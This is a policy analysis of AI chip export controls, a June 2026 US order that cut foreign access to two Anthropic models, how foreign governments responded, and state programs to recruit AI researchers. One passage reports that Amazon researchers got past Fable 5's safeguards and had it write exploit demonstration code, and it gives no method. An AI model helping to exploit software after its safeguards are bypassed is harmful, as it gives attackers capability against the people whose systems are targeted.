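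The most plausible effect of the controls was to change who buys Chinese accelerators. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies could buy Nvidia's chips and had little commercial reason to use weaker domestic ones. The market researcher TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would hold half of the country's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. India's C-DAC and France's CII never had a protected market of that size. Beijing's own restrictions account for some of the shift to Chinese chips since mid-2025.

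Without the export controls, Huawei would probably have kept ordering from TSMC, and its accelerators would be faster and more numerous but wholly dependent on Taiwan. SMIC might have had EUV machines and therefore more advanced factories, but it would have had fewer Chinese customers for its best chips and would still have needed ASML's engineers. The controls have probably reduced China's total computing power and increased the share that it produces itself. It is much less certain that they have increased the amount it can produce alone, because without them SMIC's better factories might have more than made up for having fewer Chinese customers.

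### What the lag in AI models can show

Chinese AI models are closer to American ones than the difference in chips alone would suggest. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index of capability, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap varying between four and fourteen months. In October 2025 it had put the average lag of open-weight models from all countries at about three months. That estimate is shorter partly because it includes American models, such as Meta's. Chinese companies now publish many of the strongest open-weight models, so their progress also spreads capability to other states.

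A lag in months can be roughly compared with a shortage of chips. Epoch AI has found that the training compute of leading models grows four- to fivefold each year. At that rate, a seven-month lag corresponds to training runs 2.2 to 2.6 times smaller than the leader's. The American lead in total computing power is probably much larger, so Chinese developers must have made up the difference in other ways or concentrated their chips on a few training runs.

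Chinese AI developers could use Nvidia chips that they had bought legally, smuggled or rented. DeepSeek trained its best-known early model on H800s, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the first export controls. Developers could also learn from published research and the outputs of American models, which helped them avoid some failed experiments. They also worked hard on efficiency, and a Brookings article quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress for this reason. But efficient methods help anyone who learns them, and a developer with more chips can use them on a larger scale. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips.

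The seven-month figure can't show whether the controls worked or failed. It measures finished models on public tests, but a chip shortage also limits how many people can use a model, how long it can work on each problem, and how many experiments researchers can run at once. Nobody knows what the lag would have been without the controls, so it can't be attributed to them either. A good test would be whether the lag grows as Chinese developers use up older Nvidia chips and rely more on Huawei's.

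### Independence gained or time gained

Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* argues that controls have sped up Chinese investment and workarounds while threatening the revenue that pays for American research. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued for years that keeping American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. Nvidia stood to gain a great deal if he won that argument, but Chinese accelerator makers have acquired customers they would have struggled to win from Nvidia. The case against controls is strongest on China's increased effort and its companies' gains in their home market. It is weaker on capability, since Huawei's best chip fell from about four-fifths of the speed of Nvidia's to about a third.

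Defenders of the controls emphasize that gap. They think the main mistake has been leaky enforcement, and they can point to the TSMC dies, the smuggled chips and the tools that allies kept selling. The Hudson Institute, for example, has published criticism of the decisions to allow the H20 and H200. On this view, a consistent policy would have left China with much less. That is plausible, but it also means the record so far tests only partial denial. A stricter policy might have slowed Chinese chipmakers more, but it might also have led Beijing to protect and fund them sooner.

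The two sides often measure different things. Chinese chips, like Soviet computers, can improve every year and still fall further behind the leading ones, which matters a great deal for training frontier models. Running a particular model for military planners requires only enough adequate chips, and China probably has those already.

This assessment could still change, because EUV machines and high-bandwidth memory change more slowly than accelerators, and Chinese companies have the money to keep working on both. If Chinese EUV machines produce good chips in quantity by the early 2030s, the refusal to sell China EUV machines will have delayed it by more than a decade, counting from 2019. The refusal would then no longer limit what Chinese factories can print, and ASML would have a competitor.

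## How governments reacted when access to US models was cut

China had years of warning that the United States might deny it technology. In June 2026, an American order also cut off Europe, India, Japan and South Korea from two new AI models. These governments are friendly with Washington and had mostly been able to buy what they wanted, so their reactions might show whether a sudden refusal makes such a state start building its own technology.

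### Nineteen days in June

On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was meant for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in its Project Glasswing, who use it to defend software against attack.

The order arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June, Washington time. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it barred all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

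Formally, the order was a license requirement. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic needed American permission before letting any foreign national use the models. The order made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but British citizens lost access along with everyone else.

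Officials acted after researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify weaknesses in software. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but if its tests were sound, foreigners could have got this particular help from a Chinese supplier throughout the cut-off.

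The US government restored access in stages, starting with Americans. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could again provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations. The letter, quoted in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, also covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that, by its own account, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. Glasswing partners outside the United States were still waiting for Mythos 5.

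The way Washington made the decision gives foreign governments more reason to worry than the nineteen days do. The order took effect immediately, three days after the launch, and Anthropic says the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Jeffrey Kessler of the Bureau of Industry and Security later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). Buying from a second American company might not have helped much. Later that month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol model to partners the administration had approved, at the government's request. OpenAI said such oversight "should not become the long-term default", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026).

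Lawyers still disagree about whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Reddie explains that hosted models stay on American servers, and only access to them crosses the border. American law treats giving controlled know-how to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", but he thinks it is debatable whether this extends to using a model. If a supplier stops selling accelerators, a foreign government can keep using those it already has, but if a supplier switches off a hosted model, the government can no longer use it.

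### From national tiers to a list of suspects

Eighteen months earlier, many of the same countries had faced limits on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published in the last days of the Biden administration, extended controls on advanced chips to the whole world and added a control on the trained parameters of the most capable closed models. It sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen allies, including Japan and South Korea, could buy chips with few restrictions, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most others, including India, could each buy the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027 by default. A government could double its limit by signing a security agreement with Washington, and approved data center operators could buy more.

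The rule put ten European Union members among the favored allies and the other seventeen, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle group. The European Commission objected on the day the rule came out, arguing that the whole EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. A month later it announced plans for several AI "gigafactories", data centers with about 100,000 advanced chips each. The Commission had already selected its first seven smaller "AI factories" in December 2024, so the new plans may not have been simply a reaction to the American rule. The gigafactories would also depend on imported chips. A single one in Poland would have needed at least twice the country's default limit.

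The country limits never took effect. Companies generally had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025), but the Trump administration announced on 13 May that it would rescind the rule. Governments had four months to react to the threatened limits.

Malaysia responded to US suspicion by helping to enforce US policy. In 2025 officials in Washington were reportedly drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand, because Chinese companies were using data centers there. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* reports that from 14 July Malaysia required a permit to export or transship high-performance American AI chips. Malaysia's large data center industry runs on these chips, so reassuring the United States probably made more sense than trying to replace it as a supplier.

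This did not keep Malaysia off the list that Washington published in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement took effect on 19 November under the same rule that restricts Chinese companies' use of foreign data centers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the rule's reason for naming the five countries, which is that American officials see a "higher-than-normal risk" that chips sold there will end up in China. The bureau will judge applications case by case and consider how well each government controls its own exports and cooperates with American enforcement, so Malaysia's permits might still help it get licenses.

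The US government can add other countries later, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says suppliers also need a license for the United Arab Emirates unless only preapproved organizations are involved, though A&O Shearman says the bureau will presume approval there.

The exemption for American companies may have the largest effect on what the five countries can do alone. Exporters don't need a license to ship chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as they file monthly reports. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. This encourages the five countries to rent computing power from American companies, which would have to obey the next order from Washington. The five will also find it harder to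 design their own chips, because a designer based in one of them generally needs American approval before a foreign factory can make the designer's most advanced products.

It is too early to say how the five governments will respond. The Rio Times' *US Rule Targets AI Chip Shipments to Brazil* (2026), published the day after the rule came out, included no statement from Brazil's government but mentioned an earlier Brazilian offer to trade minerals for chips. That would be another attempt to secure access, much like Malaysia's.

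The November rule also formally ended the 2025 tiers and the control on model parameters. This offers foreign users little reassurance, because the June 2026 order came in a private letter to one company.

### What was already under way

The simplest way to tell whether the cut-off made governments try harder is to compare their plans before and after 12 June. The EU, India, Japan and South Korea all had programs to build their own computing capacity or models by that date.

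| | Aim before 12 June | Money planned or budgeted | Already working |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Up to five gigafactories | €20 billion from public and private sources | The JUPITER supercomputer, with about 24,000 Nvidia chips |
| India | Shared computing and Indian models | 103.7 billion rupees over five years | About 38,000 accelerators for shared use, and several domestic models |
| Japan | Domestic general-purpose models | About 1 trillion yen over five years | ABCI 3.0, a public system with about 6,000 Nvidia chips |
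| South Korea | Models with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's best | About 10 trillion won for all AI programs in 2026 | First models from five competing teams |

The sums are not directly comparable, because they cover different periods and South Korea's includes much more than model development. Some were also only plans. The EU, for example, hoped to raise its €20 billion, much of it from private investors.

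On 30 July 2026, seven weeks after the cut-off, the EU opened the tender for its gigafactories. The plan predated the cut-off. The Commission had announced the gigafactories in February 2025, received 76 expressions of interest by that June, and originally hoped to open the tender by the end of 2025. The cut-off may have helped to overcome the last objections. The tender added no computing power in 2026, since companies still had to bid, sign contracts and build.

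South Korea chose its five teams in August 2025 and eliminated two of them in January 2026. India approved its AI program in March 2024 and a year later chose the company Sarvam to build a national model. Sarvam presented one with 105 billion parameters in February 2026. Both countries had decided to develop domestic models at least ten months before Fable 5 went offline.

The earlier decisions were partly a response to the risk of losing access. Officials and companies had watched the United States restrict China and then propose limits for most of the world, so they might have been preparing for something like the June order. But they also wanted models that worked well in their own languages and a share of a growing industry for their own companies. They would have wanted both even if American supply had been reliable, and it is hard to tell how much each motive contributed.

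By December 2026, the cut-off had had little time to affect regular budgets. India and Japan begin their financial years in April and South Korea in January, so all three had settled their main 2026 budgets before June. The case that governments reacted will be much stronger if their 2027 budgets exceed the plans made before the cut-off and officials mention it when explaining the increase. Changes in what governments buy would also be evidence, since a government that feared another order might pay more for a domestic model or require its agencies to keep a second supplier ready.

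So far, most of this effort would reduce dependence on American models but leave these countries dependent on American chips. JUPITER, ABCI 3.0 and Japan's Noetra cluster all use Nvidia chips, and in October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. These purchases would still have been useful in June, because a state with its own cluster can run open-weight models when an American company switches off a hosted one. They would protect a country much less against a long refusal to sell chips, because it could not replace or add to the chips it had.

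These countries have also moved closer to Washington. Japan and South Korea joined the American-led Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, when it began in December 2025. India joined in February 2026, and the EU has since joined. Membership suggests these governments want a secure place in those supply chains, which is a different strategy from doing without them. The first three joined before the cut-off, so the cut-off can't explain their decisions either.

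Companies also kept buying American models. Anthropic says India's Tata Consultancy Services is giving Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries. India is therefore both building its own models and becoming more dependent on American ones.

The episode would be weak evidence even with better data. Fable 5 had been available for only three days, so few hospitals or banks can have depended on it, and users could switch to Anthropic's older models. The order also hit every foreign country at once, so there is no unaffected country for comparison. If they all increase spending in 2027, the cause could be the cut-off, OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6, or the progress of AI.

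Mythos 5 offers a somewhat better test, because foreign partners were still waiting for access after Americans had regained it. Researchers could test whether countries with Glasswing partners spent more on their own cyber defense tools than similar countries without them. This comparison would also be flawed, because Anthropic presumably chose partners in countries that were already strong in cyber defense.

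### A proposal for "AI latency"

A month before the cut-off, Ward-Jackson and McBride (2026) proposed in *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* that Europe prepare for one by copying the logic of nuclear latency. They argue that Europe can't afford to compete with the best American and Chinese models, citing an estimate that a fully European set of digital technologies would cost $300 billion and take ten years. But they think relying entirely on foreign models is unsafe. They want Europe to be able to produce a "good enough" model quickly if it loses access, much as Japan could build a bomb but has chosen not to.

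They would begin with a coalition of willing countries, because waiting for all of Europe to agree might take too long. To join, a country would need a national laboratory, company or agency with real experience of open-source AI, such as Mistral in France or an enlarged AI Security Institute in Britain. The coalition would then do five things:

1. Run a permanent program to adapt leading open-weight models. This would include distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one.
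2. Invest in valuable datasets and in shared computing power located in Europe.
3. Train and keep people who understand every stage of making a model.
4. Use open-source models in government, and practice switching between suppliers.
5. Agree in advance on what counts as a crisis and would start a rapid expansion.

The fifth element is the trigger, which Ward-Jackson and McBride suggest might be a sudden export restriction, a divergence in regulation, or a loss of online access that affects critical sectors. They compare it to Article 5 of the NATO treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. Without an agreed trigger, they expect governments to argue about whether there is a crisis at the moment they need to act.

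The June order shows how hard this trigger would be to write. It was a sudden export restriction, but it probably did little damage to critical sectors. If the coalition had started a crash program on 13 June, Fable 5 would very likely have returned before the new model was ready. A two-step trigger might work better. Governments would immediately switch to another supplier or an open-weight model, and start training a large model only if the outage continued. In June, practice in switching would have been the most useful of the five elements, and it is also one of the cheapest.

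A "good enough" model would be adequate for many public services but a poor replacement for Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better than any other model at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. A country defending its power grid against an attacker using such a model might need one just as capable. The proposal is therefore weakest in cybersecurity, the field that led Washington to cut off access.

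The coalition's plan also depends on foreign companies continuing to publish open-weight models. Ward-Jackson and McBride recommend copying Singapore's SEA-LION program, which adapts the American Llama and Chinese Qwen models to Southeast Asian languages. If American and Chinese companies stopped publishing, the coalition could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but unlike Japan's plutonium, they would soon be outdated. The coalition might then train its own model from scratch, though this would bring back much of the expense the plan was designed to avoid.

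### Buying access or sharing the cost

The economist Luis Garicano and others think Europe should concentrate on using AI, whoever makes it. They think most of the economic gain comes from applying models throughout the economy, and that money spent on a second-rate substitute can't be used for that. The June episode gives this view some support, because access returned within three weeks and most users had alternatives.

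The following numbers are invented to illustrate when a reserve capability is worth its cost. Suppose the reserve costs a country €1 billion a year, losing all access to American models costs it €100 million a day, and the reserve would prevent 40 percent of that cost. The reserve then saves €40 million per day of outage, so it breaks even only if the country loses access for an average of 25 days a year, such as through one 100-day outage every four years. The June cut-off lasted nineteen days and affected only two models, well short of that threshold. Ward-Jackson and McBride would object that the same engineers and computers are useful in normal times. If that usefulness were worth €600 million a year, the reserve would need only ten days of outage a year to break even.

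Buyers can also reduce their risk by using several suppliers and getting promises of continued service. Such a promise from Anthropic would not have kept Fable 5 running, though, because the company obeyed the June order despite objecting to it. Using several American suppliers protects a buyer better against one company's failure than against a US government decision.

Pooling is meant to make a non-American alternative affordable. Ten countries that each train a modest model pay for much of the same work ten times, while one joint program could train a larger model and let every member run its own copy. The EU already shares the cost of supercomputers this way. A model is also easier to share than a power plant, since the members' copies would keep working if the partnership broke down. But the country that hosts the computers for training the next version could keep them for itself in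 a crisis. Iran had a similar experience with Eurodif, whose plant was in France.

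## State programs to recruit and keep AI researchers

A state can lock up its plutonium or its AI accelerators, but the people who know how to use them can resign, emigrate or retire. Suppliers also lose know-how when people leave, as they did with Abdul Qadeer Khan's centrifuges and China's prototype EUV machine.

U.S. chip rules issued in October 2022 required American citizens and permanent residents to get a license before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and some Chinese-American executives left their jobs. But permanent residents can avoid the requirement by giving up their green cards, and it never applied to most of China's engineers.

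Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists in June 2025. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* argues that people can forget, lose or suppress knowledge, contrary to the common remark that it can't be destroyed. Far more people have the know-how behind AI than behind nuclear weapons, and much of it is in published papers, so a state is more likely to lose it through emigration than through killings.

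### What China offers

China began the Thousand Talents Plan in 2008 to recruit leading scientists. Between 2011 and 2017, its youth branch, Young Thousand Talents, offered more than 3,500 researchers money to move to China full-time, according to Axios' *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says* (2023). China stopped promoting the main plan amid American investigations of scientists, then revived it under other names. The new drive, led by a program called Qiming, typically offered signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Taipei Times (2023).

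Under its 2026 terms, the National Natural Science Foundation of China offers younger scientists a grant of 1 to 3 million yuan over three years. Applicants must have a doctorate, have been born in 1986 or later, and normally have worked abroad for three consecutive years. A job in a company's research laboratory counts, and foreigners with no Chinese ancestry may apply. Winners must quit their foreign jobs and work full-time in China for at least three years.

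Employers and cities also offer incentives. A satellite institute in Shanghai offers permanent posts, housing and priority in the allocation of graduate students, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Microsat Academy seeks top overseas PhDs* (2026). The city's Pudong district pays some recruits 3,000 yuan a month towards housing for up to three years and helps them get residency, according to its *Application guide for the 2025 Pudong 'Pearl Talent Plan' direct recognition channel* (2025). The housing payments total at most 108,000 yuan, so an ambitious scientist probably cares more about the laboratory and the students.

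China also tries to keep in touch with students who have left. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Overseas Talent Recruitment* includes the 2016 rules of a scholarship worth up to $16,000 for doctoral students who pay their own way abroad. The rules provide for tracking recipients and helping them return. In October 2025 China added a visa for young foreign science and technology graduates that doesn't require a job offer. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of vouchers in July 2025 for companies that rent computing power, which would help a returning researcher start a company.

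### What the grants achieved

The best study of these programs covers the first four groups of Young Thousand Talents recruits, from 2011 to 2013. Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang published it in *Science* in 2023, and the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions summarizes it in *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*. The three researchers first compared 399 scientists who accepted the award with 73 who turned it down.

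| Before the offer | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---:|---:|
| Papers per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Average annual research grants (2010 dollars) | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The program attracted good scientists but mostly missed those who already had their own laboratories abroad. Shi and his co-authors matched each returnee with a similar scientist who had stayed at a foreign university. After returning, the recruits published 27 percent more papers than their matches and about 2.4 times as many as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory. When the study accounted for funding and team size, the last-author ratio fell to 1.4. Much of the gain therefore came from giving young scientists money and staff that they would have waited years for elsewhere.

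Matching can't remove every difference between the groups. The scientists who returned may have been unusually keen to run a laboratory, and might have managed to do so abroad if they had stayed. The study also covers all of science and technology, and the recruits' advantage was largest in chemistry and the life sciences, where research needs expensive equipment and large teams. In AI the expensive equipment is computing power, which American export controls make scarcer in China. The same grant may therefore buy a returning AI researcher less.

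### Where leading AI researchers study and work

In 2019 MacroPolo, a small American think tank, studied researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. MIT Technology Review's *China's path to AI domination has a problem* reported that the number of Chinese AI researchers had grown tenfold in a decade, but most lived abroad. MacroPolo then built a tracker that uses a researcher's first degree as a rough sign of national origin, and repeated the analysis for the 2022 conference.

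| NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Share of those at US institutions with a Chinese first degree | 27% | 38% |

Most of the change in these figures came from researchers who had studied in China and were now doing conference-level work there. The last two rows suggest that the change was not a flight of talent from the United States to China. Chinese graduates working at American institutions made up about 16 percent of all authors in both years (27 percent of 59, and 38 percent of 42), and their number rose because the conference was growing. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* found that the United States was still the leading destination for the most elite researchers, roughly the top 2 percent.

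In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed individual researchers instead of comparing conferences. The 2019 sample of 675 authors included 100 who had studied in China and worked at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. With a sample this small, the true share moving to China could plausibly be from 5 to 18 percent. The ten included Yang Zhilin, who founded Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, so the headcount understates what China gained.

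Established researchers had mostly stayed, but new graduates were behaving differently. In 2019, 37 percent of the authors with Chinese first degrees worked in China. The tracker doesn't give the 2022 share, but it was about 60 percent if nearly everyone at Chinese institutions had studied in China, as the 2019 figures imply. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites an analysis of the 2025 conference by The Economist that puts the share at nearly 70 percent. City AM calls that more than double the 2019 share, which doesn't quite match Sheehan and Zhuang's 37 percent, but the share clearly rose.

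### DeepSeek's authors, and what names on papers leave out

Johnston and Zegart, in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of the people behind the Chinese company's models. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers 356 people credited on seven DeepSeek papers. They found affiliations for 271 of them, and 145 of those, or 53.5 percent, had worked and studied only in China. The share among all 356 would be 65 percent if the other 85 had also worked and studied only in China, and 41 percent if none of them had.

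Eighty of the DeepSeek authors had some American affiliation, and they were the most cited group. Most of them are now in China. Johnston and Zegart conclude that American institutions train researchers who leave, but their sample can't show how often this happens, because it starts with people who wrote papers for a Chinese company. Chinese researchers who stayed at Google or Stanford had little chance of being included. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is much better for measuring departures. The DeepSeek data better support the conclusion that China can now staff a leading laboratory largely with people it trained itself.

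Neither study can measure tacit skill, the practical judgment that researchers gain by working on large training runs. An engineer who knows why a run on thousands of chips has failed may publish nothing, yet be worth more to a laboratory than several prolific authors. A paper with two hundred authors rarely shows who made the important decisions. Citation counts don't reliably measure skill either. The median count for DeepSeek's authors more than doubled in a year, partly because the company's own papers became famous.

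Closed laboratories leave a larger gap in the data. Researchers can study DeepSeek this way because it publishes long author lists, but the leading American companies now publish much less about their best models. A researcher who moves from a university to one of them may disappear from the conference data just when their work becomes most relevant to frontier AI. Times Higher Education's *China produces more AI research than US, UK and EU combined* reports a broader estimate of 30,000 active AI researchers in China, but it is unknown how many of them could lead the training of a frontier model.

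A group's share of researchers can also fall while the group grows. The share of NeurIPS authors with first degrees from American universities fell from 20 percent in 2019 to 12 percent in 2025, but their number probably more than doubled, because the conference grew from about 1,400 papers to more than 5,000.

### Pull from Beijing, push from Washington

The Young Thousand Talents study gives some idea of what recruitment money can do by itself, because its recruits returned before the United States began investigating Chinese scientists or restricting China's access to AI chips. The money attracted people early in their careers, but those with good jobs abroad mostly refused.

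American policy made staying in the United States less attractive from 2018. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays, talk of banning Chinese students, and prosecutions that often collapsed. In a 2021 survey they cite, 42 percent of university researchers who identified as Chinese felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Yet only 13 of the 100 researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample left. Many of the others already had professorships or jobs at large companies, and probably had permanent residency. Visa rules do more to stop students who haven't yet arrived.

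Most of the rise in the share of Chinese graduates working in China, from 37 to about 60 percent, happened between the 2019 and 2022 conferences. Authors submitted their papers for the 2022 conference in May of that year, five months before the countrywide chip controls, so the controls can't explain that increase. The grants probably didn't cause it either, because the amounts for young scientists had hardly changed in a decade. Visa restrictions, the growth of Chinese AI companies, and the pandemic, which nearly stopped travel between the two countries, are more likely causes.

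Good research opportunities at home may now be the strongest attraction. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* quotes Sheehan as saying that five or ten years ago people had to come to the United States to do the best AI research, but that China now has many such opportunities. It also reports that Yao Shunyu, a prominent OpenAI researcher, left to become chief AI scientist at Tencent. A doctoral student in Texas told KrASIA that about 30 percent of the AI researchers around him go back to China. This is one person's impression, but new graduates plausibly return more often than the established researchers in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample.

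The June 2026 cut-off, which included Anthropic's own foreign staff, gave foreign researchers in the United States a new reason to consider jobs elsewhere. Any effect on migration would take a year or two to appear in conference papers and would be hard to separate from the effects of other policies, such as the $100,000 fee the US government imposed on many new skilled-worker visas in September 2025.

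### Keeping researchers from leaving

China has also begun to restrict travel by its AI researchers. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report of May 2026, says some founders, researchers and executives at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now need official approval to travel abroad. Beijing had long applied such rules to nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies, but rarely to people at private firms. By September it had extended the rules to the spouses and children of some executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and neither gives the number of people affected.

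The travel restrictions followed a dispute over Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. Meta bought it for $2 billion, Beijing ordered Meta to undo the purchase, and the authorities investigating the case barred two of the founders from leaving China. Bloomberg's sources said the restrictions were not necessarily connected with the case.

A separate regulation took effect on 15 September 2026. Zhou (2026) explains in *China's new exit and entry regulation* that the government may now stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export-control rules and may have endangered industrial or technological security. The regulation sets no time limit for these bans, and if national security is involved, officials need not tell the person about the ban.

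An October proposal could make such violations easier to commit. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that China wants to control exports of 23 AI technologies and would count running a covered model on foreign computers as an export. The draft exempts open-source technology, so it would not affect most of what DeepSeek publishes.

Exit controls can keep the researchers a country already has, but they may discourage others from coming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without travel restrictions 30 leading researchers would leave a country each year and 200 researchers would return from abroad. Restrictions that cut departures to 10 would keep 20 researchers, but they would cause a net loss if they deterred more than 20 of the 200 from returning. A scientist in California considering a three-year grant now has to ask whether the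 government would let her leave when it ends. The reports in The Straits Times and The Business Times warn that ambitious engineers may also go abroad earlier, before they become important enough for the rules to cover them.

### Buying talent: the UAE and India

The United Arab Emirates has far fewer citizens with AI expertise than China, so it recruits almost entirely from abroad. It offers skilled foreigners ten-year residence visas and charges no personal income tax. In 2019 Abu Dhabi founded a graduate school, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The university gives students full scholarships and hired its president, Eric Xing, from Carnegie Mellon. This approach can produce working models within a few years, as a state research institute in Abu Dhabi showed when it published the Falcon open-weight models in 2023.

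Computing power is a large part of the offer. Abu Dhabi is building one of the world's largest AI data center sites with American companies, and a professor who has trouble getting chips at an American university might move just for access to them. But the chips need American export licenses, so Washington could make the offer less attractive by denying them, without stopping anyone from moving.

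Foreign staff can also leave faster than they came. During the 2026 war, Iran attacked AI infrastructure in Gulf countries and threatened the offices and employees of American AI companies, according to Small Wars Journal's *The Iran War* (2026). If many researchers decided Abu Dhabi was unsafe and left, the UAE would keep its buildings and trained models but might struggle to develop new models.

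India trains many more AI researchers than it keeps, so it mostly tries to bring its own emigrants back. Its Ramanujan Fellowship pays scientists who return from abroad 135,000 rupees a month for five years, plus 700,000 rupees a year for research. The total, including salary, is about 11.6 million rupees, or roughly $130,000. China's grant for young scientists provides up to $437,000 over three years for research alone. Another program, VAJRA, pays overseas scientists $15,000 for their first month in India and $10,000 for each further month, up to three months a year. These visitors can teach Indian students a good deal, but they add little to what India could do if they stopped coming.

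India also rents accelerators to researchers and startups at a subsidized price of about 65 rupees (less than a dollar) an hour. This may do more to keep graduates than the fellowships, because it lets them do work that would otherwise require a job at a foreign company. The American visa fee of 2025 should also help India, since Indians receive most of the visas it affects. But companies can respond by opening offices in India, and an engineer who works for Google in Bangalore adds only indirectly to India's own capability.

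### Losing talent: Iran and Russia

Iran has lost researchers on a scale that China has not. About a quarter of the 6,000 engineering faculty at its leading universities left the country between the 2018–19 and 2022–23 academic years, or 5 to 6 percent a year before any replacements, a university union official told Iran International. The number may be too high, because the official represents professors who want better conditions and Iran International is an opposition outlet based in London. But the president of Tarbiat Modares University in Tehran, Farhad Daneshju, also said in 2022 that he received a request for research leave abroad almost every week and that 60 to 70 percent of those who went never returned, according to Iran Front Page's *New chapter in Iran’s brain drain*.

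Daneshju said people were leaving because of sanctions and because bureaucracy had held up programs to keep them. Others give more weight to the government's own conduct. In *Escalating emigration and the "drought" in Iran's IT industry*, Bizaer (2022) names poor economic conditions and the lack of political and social freedom as the main reasons educated Iranians emigrate. The war has made these problems worse. The International Monetary Fund expects Iran's economy to shrink by 6.1 percent in 2026 and prices to rise by 68.9 percent, according to a Persian-language report by Iran International.

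Iran's government has authorized the passport police to work with the National Elites Foundation in monitoring the migration of elites, Iran International reports. Foreign visa rules are probably a bigger obstacle, and other countries' restrictions keep many skilled Iranians at home longer than they want. *Iran's growing exodus of young talent* (von Hein) describes a doctor who waited two years for Germany to recognize her qualifications, lost her chance of a visa when the embassy in Tehran closed during the 2025 war, and moved to Turkey to apply from there.

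Russia lost technical workers more quickly. In December 2022 its digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that about 100,000 IT specialists, roughly a tenth of the workforce of IT companies, had left that year and not returned. He added that 80 percent of them still worked for Russian companies. The government had tried to keep them with cheap mortgages, tax breaks for their employers and exemptions from military service. These measures show that it thought people were leaving because of the war and the draft at least as much as any shortage of chips.

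Some emigrants from Russia took an organization with them. The Dutch parent of Yandex, Russia's leading search company, sold the Russian business in 2024 and kept several foreign projects and more than a thousand employees. Now called Nebius, it rents AI computing power to Western customers. Emigrants who leave as a team take both their individual skills and the habits of working together that make a large AI project possible.

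### When exclusion keeps researchers at home

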